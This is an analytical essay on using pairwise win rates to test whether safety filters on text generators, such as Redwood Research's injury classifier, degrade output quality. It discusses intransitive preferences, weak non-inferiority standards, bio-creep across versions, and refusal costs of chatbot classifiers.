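Tversky treated someone as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time, which is also how "beats" is defined for policies. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that cycles in these majorities don't show that anyone ever held a cyclic preference, because a person whose ranking changes from one moment to the next can also produce them.

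Their example is a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, in 20 of 30 cases for each pair. She seems irrational until she explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and ranking the meeting places by distance from each building gives the same three rankings as those of Anna, Ben and Clara.

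They contrast her with an adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But the win rates around the circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can give a total above two. If his choices came from such a mixture, he would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

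This leads to a different test of whether a person is transitive. The model assumes that the person has some ranking at each moment, so the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. For up to five options and choices without ties, the data fit this model exactly when the probabilities satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. Psychologists call this the triangle inequality, and it is another way of writing that three win rates around a circle add up to at most two.

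Six of Tversky's eight gamblers broke the inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The participant who chose a over e just 15% of the time had totals of at most 2.15, which chance can easily produce with 20 choices per pair. The one who broke it significantly chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time, for a total of 2.35. If none of the ten people Tversky screened out would have broken the inequality significantly, then one person in 18 did, which is about what a test with a 5% error rate produces by chance.

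Regenwetter and his co-authors then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, again with 20 choices for every pair. Of the 54 sets of results, 23 fitted the model perfectly and two violated it significantly, both from the same student. They also checked 107 older sets of pooled results, including May's. Twelve fell outside the model, but only four did so significantly.

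Some evidence does support intransitive preferences. Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Geoffrey Iverson reanalysed Tversky's data with Bayesian methods in 2005 and favoured his conclusion, although Regenwetter and colleagues point out that they did not consider this kind of model. A study of gray jays found significant violations in four of 12 birds. *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* cites work on risky choices in which the overwhelming majority of people chose intransitively, and another study in which cycles persisted when people faced the same three options again.

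Some of the disagreement is about statistics. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of threshold rules and found few people whose choices fitted any of them. A more recent review of methods, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, calls violations of transitivity relatively rare but recommends checking for them before turning pairwise choices into a ranking.

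The evidence that individuals have stable, repeated cycles therefore looks weak for most people and most choices, though Tversky's rule remains a plausible way for them to arise. Fitting the model doesn't prove that someone is transitive, because a person with a real cycle who makes many mistakes could have win rates below 2/3 and pass the test.

The answer matters much less for comparing policies, because a team that pools verdicts gets the same win rates whether its raters disagree with each other or change their minds. Nobody could identify the adviser's favourite place from the majorities alone, even though her preferences were never cyclic.

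### Human judgements of generated text

None of these experiments used generated text, but machine translation researchers encountered the problem in such text more than a decade ago. At the Workshop on Machine Translation's yearly contest, raters ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, and the organisers broke each ranking into pairwise wins. In 2012 Adam Lopez reanalysed the results from 2010 and 2011. Because majority preferences between pairs of systems can form a cycle, he looked for the order of systems that conflicted least with the judgements. In some cases it was quite different from the published order.

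A rater who ranks five translations can't create a cycle within that ranking. Any cycle in the contest's totals must come from pooling different raters and sentences, or from having too few judgements. These data are therefore evidence about Condorcet's paradox, but not about whether a single reader has cyclic preferences.

*LLMFAO*, a blog post about a project that began in September 2023, shows how an ordinary human evaluation of chatbots can leave open whether preferences contain cycles. The project used the answers of 58 language models to 13 prompts. For each model and prompt, it selected the three pairs of answers that differed most in wording, which gave 2,139 pairs. Five people from a pool of 124 judged each pair, and they could call a tie. The project then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that there are no cycles.

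The design would make a cycle hard to find even without that model. The 58 models form 1,653 pairs, and the average pair was compared on only 1.3 of the 13 prompts. Different pairs were compared on different prompts, which can produce a cycle by itself. The author warned that a weak model might have been compared only with other weak models, and recommended adding comparisons to connect them. His ranking is therefore not evidence for or against cycles in people's preferences.

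The results do suggest that the raters looked at more than whether an answer was right. Claude v1 failed one of the 13 prompts and Cohere's Command failed five, but Command came third and Claude v1 sixth. The choice of opponents may explain part of this. If the raters had judged only success or failure, and called a tie when both answers succeeded or both failed, the win rate would be

W(X, Y) = ½ + ½ · (success rate of X − success rate of Y),

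and on all 13 prompts Command would have won about 35% against Claude v1. Win rates of this form cannot make a cycle, for the same reason that average quality cannot. A rater with a consistent ranking has to distinguish at least three levels of quality before a cycle is possible. Questions with a right answer are therefore safer in this respect than stories, where readers can see many shades of better and worse.

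The data from these two projects can't establish how often a reader has a stable cycle, because neither project had the same reader compare the same texts in pairs repeatedly. The experiments on gambles and applicants did repeat comparisons, but a paragraph has many features and a gamble has only two, so stable cycles could be more or less common with text than in those experiments.

### Telling the sources apart

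A team that finds a cycle can trace its source by holding parts of the comparison fixed. The simplest start is to have one rater judge all three pairs of outputs for a single prompt, with one output from each policy. The rater should judge other comparisons in between and return to the same pairs later. If he keeps repeating the same cycle, it comes from how he weighs qualities. If he gives the three outputs a stable order, the cycle came from somewhere else.

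A single round isn't enough to show that a rater's preferences are cyclic, because mistakes also produce cycles. Suppose a rater has a true ranking but gives the wrong verdict with probability e, independently each time. The probability that his verdicts on a trio form a cycle is e(1 − e), which is 9% if he makes one mistake in ten verdicts and 25% if he guesses. Repeating the round helps, because a guesser has only a 1 in 32 chance of producing a cycle and then giving the same three verdicts again. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose between each pair of five items 15 times, which was enough to distinguish people who kept changing their minds from people with cyclic preferences.

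If individual raters are consistent, the team can calculate the three win rates separately for each rater. If Condorcet's paradox caused the cycle, it disappears and each rater's results show a clear order. If most raters' results still show the cycle, the team can split them by prompt, or by kinds of prompt chosen before looking at the results. If different kinds of prompt then give clear but different orders, the cycle probably comes from the prompts. If one rater still shows a cycle on a single prompt, and only when the policies draw new outputs each time, the cycle comes from random variation in the outputs, as it does with intransitive dice.

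| Source of the cycle | Highest possible weakest link with three policies | Where a clear order returns |
|---|---|---|
| New outputs with each draw | 0.618 | With one fixed output from each policy |
| Raters who disagree | 0.667 | Within each rater |
| Prompts that favour different policies | 0.667 | Within each kind of prompt |
| One rater weighing several qualities | 1 | Nowhere, if he always applies the same rule |

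The middle column can sometimes help rule out a source early. If the three win rates add up to clearly more than two, no mixture of rankings explains them, so either some raters have cyclic preferences or the pairs used different prompts or raters. A total below two is consistent with every source in the table.

Several causes may act together, and each split of the data leaves fewer comparisons in each group. With win rates near one half and few verdicts, about a quarter of the groups will show a cycle by luck, so the number of such groups is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. In the experiment with 18 students, twelve sets of results that fitted the transitive model each contained more cyclic triples than one of the two sets that violated it. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised a related objection in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*,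 whose index of intransitivity was not based on any model of how people choose. Forcing a choice between two equally good outputs adds more random verdicts, which is a reason to let raters call a tie.

A team has to plan for these splits before it collects the data. Evaluations often send each pair to whichever rater is free, so no one judges all three pairs for the same prompt. The pooled win rates may still be sound, but the team cannot tell whether a cycle among them came from the raters. If one person instead judges all three pairs for a prompt, well spaced among other work, the team can check this without collecting more verdicts.

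## What the standard "better almost half the time" does and does not guarantee

A team that compares only its filtered policy with the unfiltered one doesn't have to worry about cycles. The win rate is sound evidence of which policy readers prefer more often. It is weaker evidence that the filter hasn't made the stories worse, because a filtered policy often gets most of its wins in comparisons where the filter makes no difference.

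### Where the wins come from

For a given prompt, the filter would accept a random output from the unfiltered policy with probability 1 − r. When it would, both outputs in the comparison are random accepted outputs, and as Shlegeris pointed out in *Redwood Research's current project*, each policy could just as easily have returned the other's output. The filtered policy therefore wins half of these comparisons, however good or bad the accepted outputs are.

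With probability r, the filter would have rejected the unfiltered output, and the rater compares an accepted output with a rejected one. Let w be the chance that the accepted output wins. Then

W(filtered, unfiltered) = (1 − r)/2 + r · w.

In the earlier example, the generator wrote "He fell and broke his wrist" 20% of the time, and the filter rejected only that sentence. If readers prefer that sentence to its replacement 70% of the time, w is 30% and the win rate is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 46%.

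The formula also holds for a whole set of prompts if r is the average rejection rate and w weights each prompt by its rejection rate. Ziegler and colleagues report that their classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets, but 50–60% of the completions proposed during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because the system draws more proposals for difficult prompts. For this formula, r should be the first figure, since each prompt counts once in the average.

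The win rate can also be written as ½ − r(½ − w), so its shortfall from one half is the rejection rate, r, times the replacements' shortfall, ½ − w. The win rate alone does not separate these two factors. A filter scores 49% if it rejects 2% of outputs and the replacements lose every comparison, or if it rejects half of all outputs and the replacements win 48% of the time. The first filter makes the output worse every time it acts, while the second filter's replacements are preferred almost as often as the originals.

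### When a filter cannot fail

Since w cannot be negative, the win rate cannot fall below (1 − r)/2. Under the 48% standard that Ziegler and colleagues used, a filter that rejects under 4% of outputs therefore passes however bad its replacements are, even if every output it accepts is worse than every output it rejects.

| Rejection rate | Lowest possible win rate | How often replacements must win to reach 48% |
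|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | never |
| 4% | 48% | never |
| 10% | 45% | 30% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 80% | 10% | 47.5% |

The rejection rate depends on the prompts, so the choice of prompts determines whether a filter can fail the test. Shlegeris considered under 1% of random excerpts at all likely to continue with an injury. A filter that acted only on those excerpts would score above 49.5% even if its replacements lost every comparison.

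Ziegler and colleagues measured a slightly different quantity, the share of outputs that contain an injury. Their labellers found injuries in 2.4% of about 100,000 random snippets. A perfect classifier would reject exactly those snippets and could not score below 48.8%, so it would meet the standard whatever readers thought of the remaining text.

The team's real classifiers could have failed this standard, but only because they were cautious enough to reject about a quarter of all snippets, which puts the lowest possible score at 37.5%. About nine in ten of the rejected sentences were harmless, so w mostly reflects cases where one harmless sentence replaced another. The reported scores of 49.2% to 49.6% imply that replacements won 47% to 48% of the time. This is good evidence that readers lost little from the excess caution, but much weaker evidence about scenes in which an injury belonged.

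Testing only on violent excerpts removes this problem and creates a stricter test. If the filter rejects 80% of outputs there, replacements must win 47.5% of the time. A team can also keep the random excerpts and report the violent ones separately. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, recommend this for model updates because an average gain can hide a loss on one kind of input. They set a tolerance for each kind before looking at the results and release the update only if it passes on all of them. With fan fiction, the average could hide a large loss on violent excerpts. If these are 1% of prompts and the filtered policy scores 10% on them, it still scores 49.6% overall when it matches the unfiltered policy everywhere else.

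Non-inferiority trials in medicine have the same difficulty. They aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. *Through the looking glass* explains that such trials need "assay sensitivity", the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Without it, a non-inferiority trial may still succeed, because finding no difference counts as success, whereas a superiority trial will probably fail. The European Medicines Agency has therefore suggested including a placebo group where possible.

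A team could do something similar by testing a deliberately bad policy, which outputs an unrelated sentence from another story whenever the filter rejects the first draw. With a rejection rate of 1%, this policy would score at least 49%. If it passes, then the fact that the good policy also passes is not evidence of quality.

Small samples can also hide a bad filter, depending on how the team reads "almost half". The team might pass a filter unless the data show a win rate below 48%, or pass it only if the data show a win rate above 48%. Under the first rule, a bad filter passes more easily when there are fewer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an update whose true loss is four times the tolerance, with a standard error of twice the tolerance. The first rule passes this update 55.8% of the time, and the second passes it 0.08% of the time.

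Another simulation tested an update with 32 kinds of input and 512 examples of each, in which one kind was just beyond its tolerance. The first rule, adjusted for the number of kinds, released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule of the second type. The violation was tiny, so releasing that update would have done little harm. But the adjustment, which makes false alarms rarer, also made bad releases more common, and a team that adds more kinds of input to be careful could easily miss this.

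### Why a pass does not carry over to the next version

If a team compares each new version only with the previous one, every version can meet the standard while the latest loses to the first every time.

Suppose policy A always writes outputs of quality 1, where higher is better. Policy B writes outputs of quality 0 or 2 with equal chance, and policy C always writes outputs of quality 0.5. B beats A half the time. C beats B whenever B writes a 0, which is also half the time. Each policy perfectly matches its predecessor by the standard, but C never beats A. A search for cycles would miss this problem, because a cycle as defined earlier requires each policy to beat its predecessor more than half the time.

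It helps less than one might expect to require each version to win outright. Let B write a 2 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Let C write a 3 with probability q and a 0.5 otherwise. B beats A with probability p. C beats B whenever C writes a 3, and also whenever C writes a 0.5 and B writes a 0:

W(C, B) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p).

For C to beat B with probability p as well, q must be 2 − 1/p. C beats A only when it writes a 3, so

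W(C, A) = 2 − 1/p.

With p at 55%, both new versions clearly beat their predecessors, yet the last one beats the first only 18% of the time. Trybuła's condition, in the form that Vuksanovic and Hildebrand use, shows that the lowest rate independent draws can produce is 2 − 1/p for p between 0.5 and 0.618, and p² for larger p. These limits apply to one consistent rater and one prompt. If raters disagree or prompts favour different policies, the rate can fall to 2p − 1, because the win rates of the second version over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third can add up to as much as two.

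| Win rate at each of two steps | Lowest win rate of last against first, one rater and one prompt | Lowest with several raters or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 18.2% | 10% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 65% | 42.3% | 30% |
| 70% | 49% | 40% |
| 75% | 56.3% | 50% |

Two successive wins guarantee that the last policy is at least level with the first only if each win rate is at least about 71%, or 75% with several raters or prompts. A filter meant to leave quality unchanged will never have win rates close to that.

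Such losses can occur even though filters can only remove outputs. The earlier generator has nine equally likely outputs, ranked from 1 to 9, and the filter accepts only outputs 2, 4 and 9. The team then adds a second filter, which accepts only output 4.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first-named policy |
|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} against the original | 50% |
| {4} against {2, 4, 9} | 50% |
| {4} against the original | 38.9% |

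The last policy always writes output 4, which beats three of the original nine outputs and ties with one, so it scores 3.5/9. The second filter removed one output better than output 4 and one worse, which looked harmless only in comparison with the very unusual selection of outputs that the first filter had left.

Two filters in a row are equivalent to a single filter that accepts only what both accept, so the formula for the win rate still applies. If the filters together reject a share R of the original policy's outputs, the final policy's win rate against the original is at least (1 − R)/2. For example, if each of two filters rejects 25% of what reaches it, R is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 43.75%, and the lowest possible win rate is 28.1%. The lowest possible win rate for each step on its own, against the policy it filters, is 37.5%.

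A policy's score falls to 28.1% only if its replacements lose every time, in which case the separate steps would score far below the 48% standard. If both steps instead score 48%, accepted outputs beat rejected ones 42% of the time at each step. The final score still depends on how often the final policy's outputs beat those the first filter rejected, which neither comparison measured on its own. With one rater and one prompt, Trybuła's condition allows this rate to be as low as 28.8%, which would make the final score 43.2%. Adding the two-point losses from each step would predict 46%. Even if both steps score 50%, the final score can be as low as 47.3%.

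Many small steps are the most dangerous case, because each may be small enough to pass. For example, suppose ten filters are applied in turn, and each removes the best 4% of the remaining outputs. Each filtered policy scores exactly 48% against the one before it and passes. After ten steps, the filters have removed the best 33.5% of the original outputs, and the final policy scores 33.2% against the original. A comparison with the original would have revealed the loss at the second step, where the score is 46.1%.

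Drug researchers call this kind of gradual loss *bio-creep*. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* describes how four drugs, each tested against the one before, could all pass even though the fourth is inferior to the first. It recommends comparing every drug with the same high-quality control. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine prevention, similarly recommends basing the margin for a new drug at least partly on the existing drug's original placebo trials, not only on a later trial against a competitor.

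Drug trials usually measure effects on a numerical scale, where averages cannot form a cycle. Losses still accumulate across trials because each trial allows a small one. Win rates have this problem too, but they can also form cycles, so the final policy can lose badly even if no single step showed a loss.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same danger in medical software whose developers keep updating its model. One simple policy, Reset, approves an update if it is acceptable compared with the current version. Another, Baseline, compares every update with the version that regulators first approved. Neither policy limits the number of mistakes over a long series of updates. In simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under policies without such a limit.

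Comparing with the first version prevents the losses that come from a chain of different opponents. But if the fifth version is much better than the first, a sixth version can lose all of that improvement and still pass. Feng and colleagues note that Reset, by contrast, encourages the model to improve over time. A team might reasonably require comparisons with both the original and the version in use.

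Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows that if every version is just beyond the acceptable error rate, the risk of ever deploying one keeps growing with each attempt, even when each check uses 99.5% confidence. At 95% confidence, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one bad version passes. A fixed baseline doesn't solve this, so the team has to make the check stricter as the number of attempts grows.

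### Small gains and large losses

Win rates don't measure how much better one output is than another, so a policy can pass the standard and still write nonsense almost half the time. Suppose policy Y always writes a competent sentence worth 50 points out of 100. Policy X writes a sentence worth 51 points 51% of the time and nonsense worth 0 points the other 49%. X beats Y 51% of the time and passes, although its average quality is about 26 points.

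A filter is less free to cause disasters than policy X, because it can only make an output more common by removing others. If it accepts 75% of the outputs on a prompt, no output becomes more than a third more likely. The filter is dangerous on prompts where it accepts very little. Suppose that in a sword fight the generator writes nonsense 1% of the time, and that the filter accepts all of the nonsense, because it describes no injuries, but only 1% of the outputs that make sense. The filtered policy then writes nonsense half the time. A random sample of fiction seldom includes such prompts. A single generator trained to imitate the filtered policy lacks even this limited protection. It can produce sentences that the original would never have written, and its win rate can fall to zero.

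Ratings would show the size of a loss. For one prompt, the change in average quality is

Q(filtered) − Q(unfiltered) = r · [Q(accepted) − Q(rejected)].

Average ratings also work better over a series of versions. If each of ten versions loses at most 0.05 points compared with the one before, the total loss is at most 0.5 points, provided that raters use the scale in the same way throughout. But the formula still contains r, so an average over prompts on which the filter rarely acts has the same weakness as the win rate. On a scale from 1 to 5, a filter that rejects 4% of outputs can lower the average by at most 0.16 points.

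The case against ratings is that they may add little and are less reliable. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes an evaluation in which annotators scored each of two completions from 1 to 5, could mark common types of failure, and then said whether one was "much better" or "slightly better". Counting the strength of preference did not change the order of the models. This is some evidence that the strength of preference rarely matters when people rank ordinary chat models. It is less relevant to a filter, which can produce rare but severe losses on particular prompts. An unchanged ranking also does not show that each model was close enough to its competitor to pass a fixed standard.

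Reliability is a more serious objection if the team uses an LLM judge, a language model in place of a human rater. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, judges that saw two responses together did better than judges that scored one response at a time. Without worked examples, the advantage in preference accuracy was as large as 18.0%. When the single-response judges were given examples, the gap was still 15.1% on average. One answer is to have the rater see both completions and score each, as the *Command A* annotators did, so that the rater can compare them.

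*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues from theory that win rates should be the sole focus. It proves that a form of win rate is the only kind of evaluation that meets two conditions for consistency with pairwise preference data. The result concerns what a team can learn from comparisons alone. It is a good reason not to infer the size of a loss from data that record only wins and losses, but I see no conflict with collecting ratings as well.

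A cap on severe losses requires less of raters than a full scale does. The team might count a severe loss whenever the filtered completion gets a 1 and the unfiltered one gets a 4 or 5. Some severe losses will occur by chance even between two samples from the same policy, so the team should subtract the severe wins, where the scores are reversed. Comparisons in which the filter would have accepted both outputs then cancel out on average, and the remaining difference comes from the outputs it rejected.

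With such a check, a filter must meet two requirements instead of one, so it is no easier for a bad filter to pass. Companies face a similar choice when they test product changes on their users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) adds separate tests for deterioration to the usual tests for improvement and non-inferiority. In its simulations, the extra tests slightly reduced the rate of false non-inferiority findings and had no practical effect on the chance of recognising a truly non-inferior change.

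The main difficulty in capping severe losses is collecting enough data. If 300 comparisons contain no severe loss, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but only for the kind of prompt it tested. Zhang and colleagues keep the existing model whenever the evidence is insufficient. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, this happened every time because the samples were too small to certify any update. A team that wants a cap on severe losses in violent scenes therefore has to collect several hundred comparisons from those scenes, because a random sample of 5,000 excerpts would supply fewer than 50.

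## Measuring a filtered policy against the unfiltered one

A team can compare a filtered policy with the unfiltered one using the direct procedure described earlier. For each prompt, the team draws one output from the generator, then draws again until the filter accepts one, and asks a rater which of the two is better. The rater should see the two outputs in random order, without knowing which policy each came from.

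The random order cancels out some raters' preference for whichever text they read first. If the filtered entry always came first and raters chose the first of two equally good texts 52% of the time, the win rate would be two points too high, which is the whole margin that the 48% standard allows.

The team also needs a rule for prompts where the filter accepts nothing. Ziegler and colleagues counted these as losses after 100 failed draws. If they had left them out, they would have judged the filter only on prompts it could handle.

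Careless raters are especially a problem here because random answers produce a win rate of 50%, which is a perfect result for a filter. If raters guess in a fifth of comparisons, a true win rate of 40% shows up as 42%. Redwood Research staff checked 100 random comparisons from an earlier round and disagreed with the contractors on five. Four of those disagreements were about whether to call a tie. The staff had no figures for how often the contractors agreed with each other.

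### Comparisons that need no rater

When the filter would also have accepted the unfiltered policy's output, the filtered policy wins half the time on average, as explained earlier, so the team can record half a win for each such pair without asking raters. If the filter rejects 25% of outputs, raters need to judge only a quarter of the pairs.

This also makes the estimate more precise, since verdicts on interchangeable outputs only add noise. Suppose a team uses 5,000 prompts, and accepted and rejected outputs are about equally good. If raters judge every pair, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.4 points. If they judge only the 1,250 or so pairs with a rejected output, it is about ±0.7 points. To get an interval that narrow by judging every pair, the team would need 20,000 verdicts. In general, skipping interchangeable pairs reduces the verdicts needed by a factor of about 1/r².

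Skipped pairs must count as half wins in the average. Suppose replacements win 47% of the comparisons that raters judge, and the filter rejects 25% of outputs. The correct win rate is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.47, or 49.25%. A team that dropped the skipped pairs would report 47% and wrongly conclude that the filter had failed the 48% standard.

The shortcut works only if the filtered policy returns a random accepted output. In *Redwood Research’s current project*, Shlegeris described a faster process that generates ten outputs at a time and, if several pass, returns the one the classifier scores as safest. The safest output may be duller than a typical accepted one. If so, it would lose to a typical one more than half the time, and recording half a win would overstate the filtered policy's score. Raters would therefore have to judge every pair when this process is used.

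A team may also want to oversample prompts on which the filter is likely to act, but it then has to weight the results to match the real mix of prompts. For example, if violent excerpts are 1% of real prompts but half of the sample, each result on a violent excerpt gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other result gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A filtered policy that scores 40% on violent excerpts and 50% elsewhere then has a weighted average of 49.9%, whereas the unweighted average would be 45%. The weighting is easy to get wrong. Shlegeris described having to work out how to estimate quality from prompts that had been sampled with the wrong weights.

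### One set of verdicts for every threshold

Each new threshold changes which outputs the filter accepts, so the direct procedure requires new verdicts every time. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to try many thresholds without waiting for raters each time, so they asked contractors to compare pairs of outputs from the unfiltered policy and reused those verdicts to simulate any filter.

This works because any output that the filter accepts is a random output of the filtered policy, while the other output in its pair is a random output of the unfiltered policy. The verdict on the pair therefore compares the filtered policy with the unfiltered one. A pair counts twice, once from each side, if the filter accepts both outputs, and is ignored if the filter accepts neither.

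Suppose that contractors have judged four pairs for one prompt:

| Pair | Risk score of first output | Risk score of second output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 3.00% | First is better |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.40% | Second is better |
| 3 | 5.00% | 0.30% | First is better |
| 4 | 2.00% | 8.00% | Tie |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5% accepts the first output in pair 1, which won, both outputs in pair 2, of which one won and one lost, and the second output in pair 3, which lost. That is two wins from four accepted outputs, or 50%. With a threshold of 0.35%, the filter no longer accepts the winner of pair 2, and the score falls to one win from three. With a threshold of 0.05%, it accepts nothing and scores zero. The estimate for a threshold is the average of these scores over all prompts:

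estimated W(filtered, unfiltered) = average over prompts of (wins of accepted outputs + ½ · their ties) / (number of accepted outputs).

A prompt with few acceptable outputs needs more pairs. The team first estimated how often the generator produced an output that would pass a very strict threshold of 0.07%. If that share is a, the number of pairs was

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − a),

with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 100. This is the number of draws that gives a 90% chance of at least one acceptable output. Each pair contains two outputs, so the actual chance is 99% unless the maximum applies. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 10% gets 22 pairs, one with 50% gets the minimum of 4, and one with 2% gets the maximum of 100.

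The method has a small bias because it weights every prompt equally, however many of its outputs pass the filter. With only one pair per prompt and a filter that accepts half of all outputs, two thirds of the scores would come from comparisons with a rejected output, although the true share is one half. Using at least four pairs per prompt makes this bias much smaller. If rejected outputs are slightly better on average, the bias makes the filter look slightly worse than it is, which is the safer direction for an error.

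Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. This is the stricter reading of "almost half", since uncertainty counts against the filter. With fewer verdicts, the interval would have been wider and they would have had to choose a more lenient threshold. The chosen thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, compared with the 5% they had used while collecting adversarial examples, texts written to fool the classifier. These scores should not be read as probabilities of injury, because the classifier was "extremely uncalibrated", as Shlegeris noted of an earlier version.

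During training, the team measured how much the filter changed the probabilities of outputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and unfiltered policies, which requires no raters. For a filter that accepts a share a(x) of outputs on prompt x, the divergence is ln(1/a(x)), averaged over prompts. The team set it at 0.5 because an early test had found no significant effect on quality at that level. A filter that accepts about 61% of outputs on every prompt has a divergence of 0.5 even if it always removes the best 39%, so the divergence can stand in for quality only after raters have checked that kind of filter.

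### The check on 5,000 prompts

Choosing the strictest threshold that passes a test favours thresholds that passed by luck. The team therefore retested each of its four classifiers by the direct procedure, with one filtered and one unfiltered output for each of 5,000 prompts. If the filter accepted both outputs, the pair counted as a tie. Contractors judged the remaining pairs, and could choose "Equally Good" or "Equally Bad" if they could not decide.

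The table lists the four classifiers by training data. Ziegler and colleagues report the first two numeric columns. The last column is calculated from the win rate, assuming each filter rejects 25% of random outputs, the approximate rate in the published paper.

| Training data | Win rate against unfiltered policy | Prompts with no accepted output | How often replacements won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts only | 49.3% ± 0.71 | 4 | 47.2% |
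| Plus examples written by hand | 49.6% ± 0.72 | 3 | 48.4% |
| Plus automatic paraphrases | 49.2% ± 0.73 | 9 | 46.8% |
| Plus rewrites made with a software tool | 49.4% ± 0.67 | 13 | 47.6% |

The first classifier's 0.7-point shortfall comes entirely from a quarter of the comparisons, so replacements must have fallen short by 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 points in that quarter.

The size of the intervals fits the saving described earlier. A judged pair scores zero or one, which is half a point either side of one half, and a skipped pair scores exactly one half. If contractors judge a quarter of 5,000 pairs, the standard error is

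½ · √(0.25 / 5,000) ≈ 0.35 percentage points,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or ±0.69 points. The uncertainty about the replacements is four times larger, at nearly three points, because it comes from only about 1,250 verdicts per classifier.

All four filters met the standard, since the lowest interval starts at about 48.5%. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the filters did not significantly reduce quality. There is probably a small loss, though, because all four scores are below 50% and the interval for the third classifier ends at 49.93%. A loss of less than one point is too small to matter much for a typical prompt.

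The differences between the four classifiers are too small to rank them. The largest is 0.4 points, while the uncertainty in a difference is about one point if the two measurements are independent. Prompts with no accepted output also affect some scores. Counting 13 of them as losses rather than ties lowers the last classifier's win rate by 0.13 points, about a fifth of its total shortfall.

In exchange for this loss, the filters removed almost all injuries from ordinary text. Labellers had found 2,447 injurious outputs in random samples from the generator, and each classifier missed only two or three of them. A filtered policy's failure rate also depends on redrawing, because prompts that tend to lead to injuries need more draws, and each extra draw is another chance for the classifier to miss one. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each prompt by 1/a(x), the average number of draws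 it needs. They estimated failure rates between 0.002% and 0.005% for the four filtered policies, compared with 2.4% without a filter. Ziegler told Filan that labelling new outputs from all four filtered policies instead would have required four times as many labels.

These estimates are uncertain because they are based on very few missed injuries. They also apply only to random prompts, and contractors who set out to fool the classifiers could still do so. Redwood Research later acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen short of its original aim of building a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. The evidence that the filters reduce quality only slightly does not depend on whether the project achieved that aim.

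### Why the loss may have been small

Contractors judged only one added sentence, which made it easier for a filter to preserve quality. The generator's weakness probably helped too. It was a version of GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, that the team had trained further on fan fiction. They used the first part of the archive in alphabetical order, and most of it was about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. According to Shlegeris, when a character had to give his name, the model wrote "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that a poor generator may have set a lower standard for the filtered policy to match, although he thought the quality seemed acceptable. If most of a generator's sentences are mediocre, replacing one with another does little harm, but a better generator might write sentences that are harder to replace.

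The definition of quality was much looser than the definition of injury. Contractors received 30 examples and a few instructions asking for a reasonable, grammatical continuation that made sense as part of the story. Filan found this strikingly subjective. Ziegler agreed, but argued that the exact measure didn't matter much for the research as long as the team applied it consistently. That is reasonable when comparing two policies, because the same raters judge both. But a vague standard can make raters less consistent, which pushes the win rate towards one half.

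Filan also pointed out that a story can continue in many ways that make about equally good sense, whereas a player in the board game Go must choose moves much more carefully to win. Ziegler expected that on narrower tasks, such as writing a story that must reach a particular ending, a filter could not be as cautious without a significant loss of quality. The formula for the win rate shows why. When there are many equally good outputs, a replacement wins nearly half the time, so the filter can reject a large share of outputs with little loss of quality. If only one output in 20 solves the task and the filter rejects it by mistake, the replacement will usually be worse.

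The result is therefore good evidence about short continuations from this generator, but weak evidence that cautious filters generally reduce output quality very little. The same procedure would work for another task, but the team would need to measure the win rate again.

### Win rates and added refusals

Besides using a win rate, developers can measure a filter's drawbacks by counting how often it blocks answers to harmless requests. This works for the many chatbot filters that block an answer instead of drawing another one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous tasks, such as making chemical weapons. These classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

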